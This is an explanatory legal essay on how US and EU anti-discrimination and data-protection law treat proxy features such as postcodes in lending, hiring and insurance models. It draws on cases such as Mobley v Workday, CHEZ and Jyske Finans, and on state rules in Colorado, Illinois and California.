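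Finding an alternative model that reduces disparities may not settle whether a lender should adopt it. The online lender Upstart agreed to let an outside law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its model for fair lending. The firm's final report in 2024 recorded an impasse over alternatives that reduced disparities but were slightly less accurate by the measure used. The monitor wanted to disregard differences in accuracy too small to distinguish from statistical noise, and Upstart did not agree.

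### Where federal law still applies the test

The three steps in Title VII still bind employers, whatever federal agencies choose to enforce. Courts have less room than the government suggests to adopt the June 2026 opinion's lenient reading of business necessity, because under the 1991 Act the term follows *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule, are easier to remove. Four federal agencies adopted them in 1978, and the Office of Personnel Management dropped its references to them from 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists rescinding them among ten changes the EEOC planned. The proposal went to the White House for review in October,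 and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the agency as close to withdrawing the guidelines. The EEOC had apparently not published a final rule by early December.

Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would leave employers without an official benchmark but would not shield them from claims. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that plaintiffs would still rely on statistical evidence, and advises employers to keep monitoring their results. Careful employers might also lose guidance on validating tests, which helps them defend themselves.

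The Supreme Court's interpretation of the Fair Housing Act also remains binding for mortgages. In January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting its disparate impact regulation and leaving the details to the courts. HUD objected that its rules presumed discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups, but this describes the test poorly, because the plaintiff must first prove that a specific practice causes the difference. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* observes that HUD does not claim that liability under the Act is invalid.

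The California Civil Rights Department (2026), the ACLU (2026) and the National Fair Housing Alliance all filed comments on the proposal, and the department and the Alliance opposed it. In August, HUD (2026) added a proposal to remove disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. Comments on the second proposal closed on 9 October, according to Williams (2026) of the National Low Income Housing Coalition. HUD had apparently finalised neither proposal by early December, so its regulation remained in force. If HUD deletes the regulation, courts will have to decide for themselves how effective an alternative must be.

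### State law

States can enforce their own discrimination laws regardless of what federal agencies do. In September 2026, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance, 14 state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment and other fields.

Massachusetts has taken the clearest action against a lending model. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Earnest's model had used the "cohort default rate" of an applicant's college, the share of its former students who default on federal loans. The attorney general alleged that using this rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and set up a system for overseeing them.

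The cohort default rate works much like the hypothetical lender's postcode. It predicts something about borrowers, but it assigns each applicant the record of other people who attended the same college. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the feature was justified or whether a better one existed. The attorney general relied on the state's consumer protection law as well as federal credit law, so the CFPB's change to Regulation B removes only part of the legal basis for a similar case.

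**California** prohibits employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact, and regulations in force since October 2025 apply this to automated decision systems. Evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to its defence. Most claims under the Unruh Act, the state's general civil rights law for businesses, require proof of intentional discrimination, so someone refused an ordinary consumer loan has less protection.

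New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. They cover employment, housing, credit and other fields, and specifically address automated hiring tools.

New York State wrote disparate impact into its employment discrimination statute the same month. New York City also requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual bias audit and publish selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The city does not prohibit tools whose ratios show a disparity, but publication gives rejected applicants evidence they could not otherwise get. In 2024 the state's financial regulator told insurers to check their models for disproportionate effects and, if they find any, to look for less discriminatory alternatives.

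Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. It also explicitly restricts the use of postcodes.

### Mobley v Workday

The most closely watched hiring case is against Workday, which sells software that other firms use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, as WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer had turned him down, in one case within an hour and in the middle of the night.

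Mobley v. Workday shows why the choice between intent and effects matters. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts that showed intent, but she let his disparate-impact claims continue. She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that had delegated screening to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

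In the latest reported ruling, in June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the case includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law. Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights law did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states instead.

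No court has yet found that Workday's tools have a disparate impact. Mobley will have to show that the software, not employers' differing requirements, caused the rejections. If he succeeds, vendors will have a direct reason to search for less discriminatory models. They are better placed to do this than most of their customers because they control the training and can compare results across many employers.

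### Colorado's duty and its replacement

Disparate-impact law usually applies after a practice has harmed someone. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers of high-risk AI systems, and firms that use them, to act earlier by taking reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The Act defined this to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, and it covered systems for lending, hiring and insurance. Firms using the systems would also have had to assess their effects regularly.

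Businesses objected to the cost of complying and to the vagueness of "reasonable care," and the legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the Act, arguing that it violated xAI's freedom of speech, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado replaced the Act with SB 26-189 before the duties took effect.

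The new law, which applies from January 2027, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its main requirements are to tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, explain unfavourable results, and let them correct their data and ask for human review. An applicant rejected because of their postcode may therefore learn that it counted against them, but this law will not require the lender to check whether postcode excludes most of group B. Colorado's older discrimination statutes still apply to the decision itself.

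## How EU law sorts proxies into direct and indirect discrimination

EU law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination but allows very different defences for each. A firm discriminates directly if using a neutral feature amounts to using the protected attribute, or if the firm uses the feature because of that attribute. It can't then defend the feature by showing that it predicts accurately, and only exceptions written into the law apply. If the feature only puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the rule on indirect discrimination applies, and the firm can defend the feature as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. European disputes about proxies are therefore often about which rule applies.

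### Features that amount to the attribute

In *Dekker* (1990), the CJEU held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for that reason. Elisabeth Dekker had applied in 1981 to be an instructor at a Dutch youth training centre and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. The committee thought she was the best candidate, but the centre rejected her because its insurer would not cover her pay during maternity leave and it could not afford a replacement as well. The court held that this cost did not justify the refusal, and that the refusal was direct discrimination even though all the other candidates were women.

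On the Court's reasoning, everyone who loses out because of pregnancy is a woman. This holds even though pregnancy and sex are not closely correlated among job applicants, since most of the women are not pregnant. British courts, whose case law developed alongside the EU's, turned this reasoning into a test of "exact correspondence", as Weerts and colleagues explain. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people swim for free once they reached state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age did not. The rule discriminated directly because it disadvantaged only men, even though it did not disadvantage all of them.

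The CJEU's test is looser. In *WABE* (2021), which concerned employers' bans on religious, political and philosophical signs at work, it held that a ban on large, conspicuous signs alone could be direct discrimination because some religions require their followers to wear a head covering. Such a ban could be direct discrimination even though it also applies to someone wearing a large political badge. Weerts and colleagues suggest that the cases depend on whether the person would have met the criterion but for the protected attribute. On that reading, the link between the criterion and the attribute has to be deterministic, and a strong correlation is not enough. They acknowledge that no court has said this, but it explains the results better than any percentage would.

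A feature can also be inextricably linked to an attribute in one context but not in others. The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-16/19* (2021), known as *Szpital Kliniczny*, concerned a hospital in Kraków that wanted to reduce its contributions to a state disability fund. Its director offered a monthly allowance to employees who submitted disability certificates after a staff meeting in 2013. Thirteen employees received it, while 16 who had submitted their certificates earlier did not. Everyone in both groups had a disability, and the only apparent distinction between them was the date of submission.

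The CJEU replied that EU law also protects disabled workers from being treated worse than other disabled workers. It left the national court to decide whether the date was inextricably linked to disability, but strongly hinted that it was. The hospital apparently did not let people resubmit their certificates, so no one whose disability it already knew about could qualify. If the national court found the date neutral, the rule might still discriminate indirectly, because people who had visible disabilities or needed adjustments at work had probably had to disclose their disabilities sooner.

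Models can create this kind of link by combining columns. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that later admitted girls. Attendance alone is weak evidence of an applicant's sex, but any applicant who attended and is over a certain age is a man. Boosted trees can easily learn such a combination, but it is uncertain how complicated a combination courts would accept as an inextricable link.

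### Choosing a district because of who lives there

The CJEU's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015) is the closest EU case to a dispute about postcodes. In 1999 and 2000, an electricity company put the meters in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, compared with 1.70 metres in other districts. The company said it did this because of tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, could not read her meter to check bills she thought were too high. She was not Roma, but the Court held that the directive also protects people who suffer alongside the group that a practice targets.

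Some residents of the district were not Roma, and some Roma lived elsewhere. The Court therefore held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company introduced or maintained it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The evidence included the company's statements in other cases that Roma did most of the tampering, and its use of high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma.

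This test resembles the American one for deliberate proxies but is harder on the firm. An American claimant has to prove a discriminatory purpose, whereas under the EU test, once the evidence raises a presumption of discrimination, the firm has to prove that it introduced and kept the practice exclusively for objective reasons unrelated to ethnicity.

If the national court did not find direct discrimination, the company still had to justify the practice. The CJEU accepted that preventing fraud and protecting the network were legitimate aims, but the company had to prove how much tampering there was and why a major risk persisted years later, rather than assert that tampering was "common knowledge". It also had to show that nothing less restrictive would work, although other distributors had reportedly returned their meters to a normal height. Even then, the harm had to be proportionate to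 the aim. The Court thought the company would probably fail, since the practice stigmatised a whole district when most residents had not tampered with their meters. According to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to move the meters before the Bulgarian court ruled.

### Country of birth

Two years later, the CJEU took a much narrower approach in *Jyske Finans* (2017). The case concerned Ismar Huskic, who was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, had lived in Denmark since 1993 and became a Danish citizen in 2000. When he and his partner applied for a car loan, the lender asked him for a copy of his passport or residence permit because his driving licence showed that he was born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. It did not ask his Danish-born partner for one.

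The Court held that this was not direct discrimination, because ethnic origin depends on many factors, including nationality, religion, language and culture, and country of birth can be at most one of them. It also found no indirect discrimination, because the lender's rule applied to everyone born outside the listed countries and so did not disadvantage people of any particular ethnic origin. This second finding is the weakest part of the judgment, because it makes a rule that burdens many minorities legally safer than one that burdens a single minority.

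A lender whose credit model has a yes-or-no column for birth outside Europe therefore has some protection under *Jyske Finans*. The protection is weaker if the model gives each country its own weight, since a court can then compare people from one country with everyone else. It is weaker still if the model combines country of birth with language and surname, because together these cover several of the factors that define ethnicity. Weerts and colleagues found that all 23 people born in Laos in a well-known census dataset were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but they doubt that a court would accept even this perfect correlation as an inextricable link.

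The Court returned to the subject in *Slagelse*. The CJEU's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), describes a Danish law that seeks to reduce the share of public family housing in certain areas, defined partly by having had more than 50% "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" for five years. The Advocate General considered this direct discrimination, according to The Brussels Times' *Forced integration of migrants in Denmark can be discrimination, European court rules* (2025). The Court concluded only that the law may be ethnic discrimination, depending on circumstances for the national court to assess, as Agence Europe's *Public housing in Denmark* reports. Denmark's Supreme Court upheld the law in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Top Denmark court upholds law allowing eviction of "non-Western" residents from "ghettos"*. This gives a Danish lender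 little reassurance, since the dispute was about housing policy and not about scoring individuals.

### Career breaks and part-time work

The pregnancy cases affect any hiring model that uses months out of work as an input. In *Thibault* (1998), a French employer refused to assess an employee's performance because she had been at work for less than six months of the year, having spent part of it on maternity leave. The CJEU found direct sex discrimination even though the six-month rule did not mention sex. A model that lowers a woman's score for a gap in her CV is open to the same objection if the gap was maternity leave, and it is no defence that the developer never recorded the reason.

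Fathers can also take longer breaks to raise children, but more women than men do, so penalising these breaks usually raises a question of indirect rather than direct discrimination. The same is true of part-time work. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store kept most part-time staff out of its pension scheme. The Court treated this as indirect discrimination and said the store had to show that its policy met a real business need and was appropriate and necessary to meet it. Three years later, in *Rinner-Kühn*, the Court rejected a general claim that people who work few hours are less attached to their employer, so an employer that penalises part-time experience needs evidence about the job it is filling.

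Part-time work is also a difficult proxy in car insurance, where insurers may not use sex to set individual premiums. Part-time workers might make fewer claims because they drive less, which itself affects risk. They might also make fewer claims because more of them are women, who tend to drive more safely. In the second case, an insurer that uses part-time work to set premiums is indirectly using part of the sex difference it may not use directly. It would struggle to justify this when it could ask customers about mileage instead.

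### How far accuracy justifies a model

The law professor Philipp Hacker argued in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that firms will often be able to justify indirect discrimination by a model. Predicting job performance or default is usually a legitimate aim, and if the model predicts well, few methods based on human judgement will predict equally well with less discrimination. On this view, using a proxy will often be lawful if it is classified as indirect rather than direct discrimination.

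Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, replies that a model that accurately predicts promotions may only be predicting managers' preference for men, a point Barocas and Selbst made about US law. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell similarly argue that EU law is meant to erode existing inequality, so courts should not treat the status quo as a neutral standard. Kelly-Lyth suggests that courts could ask employers to explain why the features their models use are appropriate for the job. Hacker reads existing law as requiring no such explanation.

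Firms also argue that a biased model is better than the biased people it replaces. Hacker would accept this if the model is the least biased available and is verifiably less biased than human decisions. Kelly-Lyth points out that, by the same argument, an employer that knows its managers favour men and turns down a fairer model might be unable to justify keeping the managers' assessments. She thinks a court would be unlikely to require a particular model, because the employer could instead train its managers or give their assessments less weight.

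Hacker's argument is strongest when the outcome is objective and the firm has already looked for alternatives. It is weak for a firm that has tested only one model, because after *CHEZ* the firm has to show that no less restrictive measure would serve its aim. Saving money is generally not enough on its own to justify discrimination.

### The burden of proof when nobody can see the model

A claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The firm must then prove that it did not discriminate. For indirect discrimination, the claimant can use statistics showing that far more members of the group lose out, without knowing how the model works. EU law has no equivalent of the US four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for protection against unfair dismissal. The CJEU did not think this gap was large enough on its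 face, but said that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for a long time.

An opaque system can make a discrimination claim harder for a firm to defend. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid supplements under criteria that its staff could not understand, and men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The CJEU held that the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate, because the women could not show which criterion caused the gap. *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, argues that claimants could use the same reasoning against opaque algorithms. A firm that cannot explain its model would also find it hard to show that the model is appropriate and necessary.

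However, the women in *Danfoss* had average pay figures for both sexes, while a rejected applicant usually knows only their own result. In *Meister* (2012), a company twice rejected a software developer of Russian origin without an interview and refused to tell her anything about the person it hired. The CJEU held that she had no right to the information, but that a court could treat the refusal as one of the facts supporting a presumption of discrimination. Kelly-Lyth considers access to evidence a bigger obstacle than the legal definitions. The GDPR can help applicants obtain their own data, but that data does not show how the model scores everyone else.

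### How many proxies are direct discrimination?

Most European scholars have treated discrimination by algorithms as mainly indirect. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that this lets firms justify practices that the law should forbid outright. They use two kinds of case to argue that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination.

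One kind involves features inextricably linked to a protected attribute, such as attendance at a girls' school. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. The other kind involves bias that a model learns from people. A manager who unconsciously favours men discriminates directly. The three scholars argue that if a model trained on that manager's past decisions learns to prefer traits more common in men, the law should treat its scores in the same way. Otherwise an employer could gain a defence by using a model to make the same biased decisions.

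Critics reply that this would leave few cases for indirect discrimination to cover, since almost any historical dataset contains some human bias. Janneke Gerards and Raphaële Xenidis, in a 2020 report for the European Commission, found that algorithms blur the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination. They noted that no ruling settles whether a feature must overlap almost completely with the protected attribute for direct discrimination, or whether an overlap of 80% or 90% is enough. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell doubt that anyone could write such a threshold into software, because European courts decide what counts as disadvantage case by case.

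Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose a different dividing line, under which discrimination is direct when someone regards a person's protected attribute as a reason for treating them badly. This test works well for a manager but not for a trained model, which does not regard anything as a reason. A court would have to examine the reasons of the people who built the model or kept using it, as in *CHEZ*, or decide that a learned weight is close enough to a reason.

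The disagreement is narrower than it first seems, and mainly concerns models that learn from biased human decisions. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* has three authors, all of whom also wrote the 2024 paper with Weerts. That paper treats the use of proxies linked to an attribute only by statistical association as indirect discrimination, unless another form of direct discrimination covers them. The argument for direct discrimination is good when the model was trained on one manager's hiring choices and reproduces a preference that a claimant can demonstrate. It is much weaker when the training data record defaults or insurance claims, because no biased person decided those outcomes.

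### Both readings of the postcode table

Suppose group B in the invented lender's table is an ethnic minority. The lender approves everyone in postcode U and rejects everyone in V. Of the 500 people it rejects, 400 belong to B, which is the 80% overlap that Gerards and Xenidis ask about. But the lender also rejects 100 members of A and approves the 100 members of B who live in U. Living in V is therefore not inextricably linked to B under the British test or the one that Weerts and colleagues propose.

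The lender's reasons might still make the discrimination direct. The unaware model estimates the risk of default at 6% in U and 11% in V. Within each group, though, residents of V default only two percentage points more often than residents of U. The other three points of the difference are the proxy effect, which arises because more of V's residents belong to B. On the broader reading of direct discrimination, the lender is treating the people of V as risky largely because of their neighbours' ethnicity, much as the electricity company suspected everyone in a Roma district. On the narrower reading, the training program only found a pattern in default records, and nobody acted on grounds of ethnicity.

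A court would probably choose the narrower reading if the lender had never noticed the proxy effect. The case is harder if an analyst reported the effect and the lender kept the model. *CHEZ* covers practices that a firm maintains for ethnic reasons, and once a presumption arises, the lender must prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity. It could easily prove this for the two points that postcode contributes within each group, but not for the other three.

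If the discrimination is indirect, the claimant can easily show a disadvantage, since the lender approves 80% of A and 20% of B. Avoiding losses is a legitimate aim, and postcode helps to predict them. But the lender probably can't show that using postcode is necessary, because with rent records it could approve 60% of B and earn at least as much, as long as the records cost no more than $10 per applicant in V. In the US, the claimant would have to identify this alternative, whereas in the EU the lender has to show that no suitable alternative exists.

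Without rent records, the result is uncertain. About 89% of the applicants in V would repay, so the lender is turning most of them away because of what their neighbours do. But lending to everyone in V would cut its profit from $20,000 to $15,000, and the CJEU has never said how much profit a lender must give up.

### The Deliveroo ruling and later decisions

An Italian court applied these rules to a ranking system in December 2020. Deliveroo, a food delivery company, ranked its riders by how reliably they worked the sessions they had booked and how often they worked at busy times. Higher-ranked riders could book future sessions first. Riders who cancelled late or failed to appear lost points whatever the reason, including illness or a strike.

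Trade unions sued Deliveroo, and the Bologna tribunal found indirect discrimination against riders who took part in strikes. Italian law protects personal beliefs at work, and the tribunal took these to include trade union activity. Deliveroo argued that it treated every absence alike, but the tribunal found that doing so disadvantaged riders who went on strike, because they got fewer chances to work. The company also failed to prove how its algorithm worked. The tribunal ordered it to pay €50,000 and publicise the ruling.

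Deliveroo could not claim that its system was unable to recognise reasons for absence. *Counterfactual fairness*, a case study of the ruling, explains that the company already avoided deducting points when a rider had an accident at work or the platform malfunctioned. The tribunal concluded that ignoring other reasons was a deliberate choice. A hiring model that counts employment gaps regardless of their cause is open to similar criticism, especially if the employer excuses some gaps but not others.

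Few decisions since then have dealt with models in these fields. In 2025 the Dutch and French equality bodies found that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements discriminated by sex, and the French body classed this as indirect discrimination. Neither opinion binds a court. The CJEU had apparently not applied the inextricable link test to a credit, hiring or insurance model by early December 2026, so the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination still depends on cases about pregnancy, certificates and electricity meters.

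### When a neutral column becomes special-category data

Data protection law offers a way to challenge some proxies without proving that anyone was worse off. *OT* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of organisations receiving public money to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each declarant's spouse or partner. The CJEU held that publishing the name counted as processing special-category data, because readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

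Two later rulings widened the principle. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court held that Article 9 of the GDPR applies even if the inference is wrong or the company does not intend to learn anything sensitive. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else, because a reasonable probability that the medicine is for the customer is enough.

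Many columns in a lender's table could reveal special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR. Bank transactions may show union fees, donations to a mosque or purchases from a pharmacy, and a partner's first name may reveal sexual orientation. A lender that uses surnames and addresses to estimate applicants' ethnic origin is inferring it deliberately, so Article 9 very probably applies to the estimates. Part-time work and most career breaks fall outside Article 9 because they mainly indicate sex, which is not a special category, but a record of a break for illness is health data.

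Postcode is the hardest case. A resident of V has an 80% chance of belonging to B, but that may not be enough to bring the postcode under Article 9. *Lindenapotheke* concerned a customer's own purchase rather than information about a neighbourhood. If any statistical clue counted, Article 9 would cover most addresses in a segregated city, and firms would need an exception even to send a letter. A court is more likely to require information that supports a conclusion about the particular person, though the CJEU has not decided this point.

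Whether a column falls under *OT* matters most in consumer credit, because the Consumer Credit Directive's ban on scoring special-category data uses the GDPR's definition. A column that does is forbidden as an input, not just harder to process, even if it predicts default well and disadvantages no one.

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited the strictest protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of *OT*. The published proposal omits that limit and instead adds an exception for special-category data that remain in an AI system or its training data despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the system from using them to produce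 outputs. The proposed exception might therefore cover a lender that finds stray health data in its training records, but not one that uses them to score applicants.

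## The view that suspect features should be banned by name

Courts usually examine a firm's intentions, or a feature's effects, after the firm has used its model on people. A legislature can settle the matter earlier by listing the features that firms may not use, or the only ones they may use. Illinois has taken the first approach for postcodes in hiring, and Congress took the second for health insurance premiums.

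### The case for a list

If banned features are listed by name, developers know the rule before they build a model. An insurer barred from using credit history can delete that column and train its model on the others. Under disparate-impact law, the insurer might not learn whether it could use credit history until a court had weighed the effects, the justification and the alternatives. A list is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check the model's inputs without looking for evidence of discriminatory intent or knowing any customer's race.

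Supporters also argue that society may reject a predictor no matter how accurate it is. The usual example is credit history, which car insurers turn into a score. The FTC found in 2007 that these scores predict claims. But a review quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data* found that drivers with excellent credit paid an average of $592 a year for basic cover, while drivers with poor credit paid $1,020, even with a perfect driving record. To someone whose credit collapsed after a hospital bill, the extra 72% looks like a penalty for bad luck, and nearly every state requires drivers to buy the insurance. Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021) calls this kind of pricing data "highly questionable". A ban lets a legislature act on that objection without first proving that credit history is a proxy for race.

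### Credit scores in insurance

California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not let insurers use credit history to price car insurance. Maryland bans its use in home insurance and limits how much it can change the price of a car policy. Washington's insurance commissioner tried to suspend credit scoring by regulation, but a state court struck down the rule in 2022 because he had exceeded the powers the legislature gave him.

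Michigan's 2019 reform bars car insurers from using sex, marital status, home ownership, education, occupation, postal zone or credit score. However, it defines a credit score as the number between 300 and 850 that lenders use, so insurers can still calculate their own "insurance score" from the same credit records. They can also still price by area, as long as they do not use postal zones. An inspector might therefore find neither credit scores nor postal zones in a model that uses almost the same information.

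### Illinois's rule on postcodes

Illinois HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773*, it covers hiring, promotion, discipline and most other employment decisions. An employer may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees on the basis of a protected class. It also may not "use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". As worded, the zip code ban isn't limited to AI, although Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) describes it as a rule about "AI-driven processes". The law also requires employers to tell applicants and employees when they use AI in these decisions.

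The effect of the words "as a proxy" is unclear. One of the bill's sponsors, quoted by the Illinois House Democrats, said that it bans AI systems from considering postcodes in employment decisions, and Law360 reads it the same way. But if the legislature had wanted to ban postcodes altogether, it could have stopped after "zip codes". Illinois General Assembly's *HB3773* (2023), the bill as introduced, already included the qualification. It barred employers from considering a postcode "when used as a proxy for race" to reject an applicant. This suggests that legislators thought some uses of postcodes were acceptable. A warehouse might prefer night staff who live nearby.

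On a narrower reading, an employer breaks the rule only if it uses postcodes in order to sort people by a protected class. Using a deliberate proxy like this was already unlawful as intentional discrimination, so the clause would add very little. A court could also adopt Prince and Schwarcz's definition and ask whether postcode helps the employer partly because it correlates with a protected class, regardless of intent. That test would require the statistical analysis that a list of banned features is supposed to make unnecessary. Only the sponsors' reading would make the rule as simple as promised, and it fits the wording worst. Cautious employers will probably delete the postcode column anyway, and that may be the clause's main effect.

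State officials have not clarified this. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026), published in May, would have added rules on when and how employers must tell workers about AI, but none on postcodes. The department withdrew the proposal on 2 June so that it could work further with other state agencies. Seyfarth notes that it gave no new timetable. The department had apparently not reissued the rules by early December, but the statute applies in the meantime.

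### Closed lists for health and car insurance

The Affordable Care Act lets only age, tobacco use, location and family cover affect individual and small-group health premiums, so Congress did not have to guess which new data might reveal a person's health. An insurer that trained a model to predict illness from shopping records could not lawfully use the result to set these premiums. The law also limits how insurers use the permitted factors. They may charge smokers at most one and a half times as much as non-smokers, and states generally draw the rating areas, so an insurer cannot draw its own boundary around a poor neighbourhood.

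Insurers still have a reason to discriminate in other ways when the law limits them to a fixed list of factors for setting prices. If two customers pay the same premium and one will cost the insurer ten times as much, the insurer profits by attracting only the less expensive one. Congress also required insurers to accept sick applicants, and set up transfers from insurers with healthier customers to those with sicker ones. These measures did not remove the incentive entirely. Douglas Jacobs and Benjamin Sommers, in *Using Drugs to Discriminate* (2015), examined 48 plans and found that 12 made patients pay a high share of the cost of every drug in a common class of HIV medicines.

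California's Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, lists and ranks the factors that insurers must use to price car insurance. The driver's safety record must count most, then annual mileage, then years of driving experience. Insurers may add other factors if the state's insurance commissioner has approved them as substantially related to the risk of loss. These include the type of vehicle, marital status, and the frequency and cost of claims in the area where the driver lives. Using any unapproved factor counts as unfair discrimination, however well it predicts claims. Under the usual actuarial standard, by contrast, a price is fair if it matches the risk.

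To enforce the ranking, California's regulations give each factor a weight, which is roughly how far it moves premiums on average. Suppose driving record has a weight of 25%, mileage 15% and experience 10%, and an insurer's data support a weight of 18% for local claims frequency. The insurer must reduce the weight of claims frequency to below 10%, or increase the weights of the factors that should outrank it. California thus limits the influence of a suspect feature without removing it. As a result, drivers in areas with few claims pay more than their own risk would justify.

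### Colorado's middle course

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) names data that call for testing, rather than banning most new data sources or leaving insurers free to use them. It covers "external consumer data", meaning information that supplements traditional underwriting, such as credit scores, locations, purchasing habits, social media habits, education and court records. It also covers models that use these data, in marketing and claims handling as well as pricing.

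Under the act, unfair discrimination includes using external data that correlate with a protected attribute, such as race, sex or disability, if their use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for the group. The outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs. An insurer can therefore defend a higher average premium for one group by showing higher expected claims, but only up to the amount those claims explain. The act does not specify how to calculate that amount, and leaves the means of testing to the insurance commissioner.

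Several provisions soften the duty. The act does not require insurers to ask customers about their race or any other protected attribute. Life insurers need not test medical history or other traditional factors unless they use them in a model that also uses external data. The commissioner's rules must let insurers use sources and models that the state has already assessed and found not to be unfairly discriminatory, which could over time produce a list of approved data. Documents that insurers give the state under the act are confidential, and private plaintiffs cannot use them as evidence. This gives insurers one less reason to avoid testing, but customers may never learn the results.

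The Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft test for life insurers in 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* sets out these steps:

1. The insurer estimates whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white, using names and locations.
2. It compares approval rates for the first three groups with those for white applicants. It may control for the type and amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
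3. It looks further if a difference is statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05) and amounts to at least five percentage points.
4. It makes a similar comparison of premiums per $1,000 of cover, and looks further if a significant difference reaches 5%.
5. If either comparison crosses its threshold, the insurer fits two regressions to its own approvals or premiums. Both include all its variables, and the second also includes estimated race. If the weight on any external variable differs between the two, the draft treats that variable, and any model using it, as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must fix the problem.

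The five-point threshold can miss large differences in refusals. If an insurer approves 95% of white applicants and 91% of Black applicants, it passes, even though it refuses Black applicants almost twice as often.

The last step has a more basic flaw, because its regressions explain the insurer's decisions rather than its customers' deaths. Suppose an insurer sets premiums from postcode alone. Postcode then explains its prices completely, so adding race leaves the weight on postcode unchanged and the insurer passes, even if postcode predicts deaths mostly by standing in for race. A regression has to explain the outcome to reveal a proxy effect. In the invented lender's table, adding group membership to a regression explaining defaults reduces postcode's weight from five percentage points to two. Adding it to a regression explaining the lender's approvals would leave the weight unchanged.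 With a more complicated model, the weight probably would change, but partly because a simple regression approximates such a model badly. The draft sets no minimum for the change, so the variable would fail even if the change were trivial.

The industry mostly complained about the burden. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*, an actuary at the American Council of Life Insurers calls the state's approach "extremely prescriptive" and says it will discourage innovation. The council later drafted its own test, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) sent the state comments on it in July 2024.

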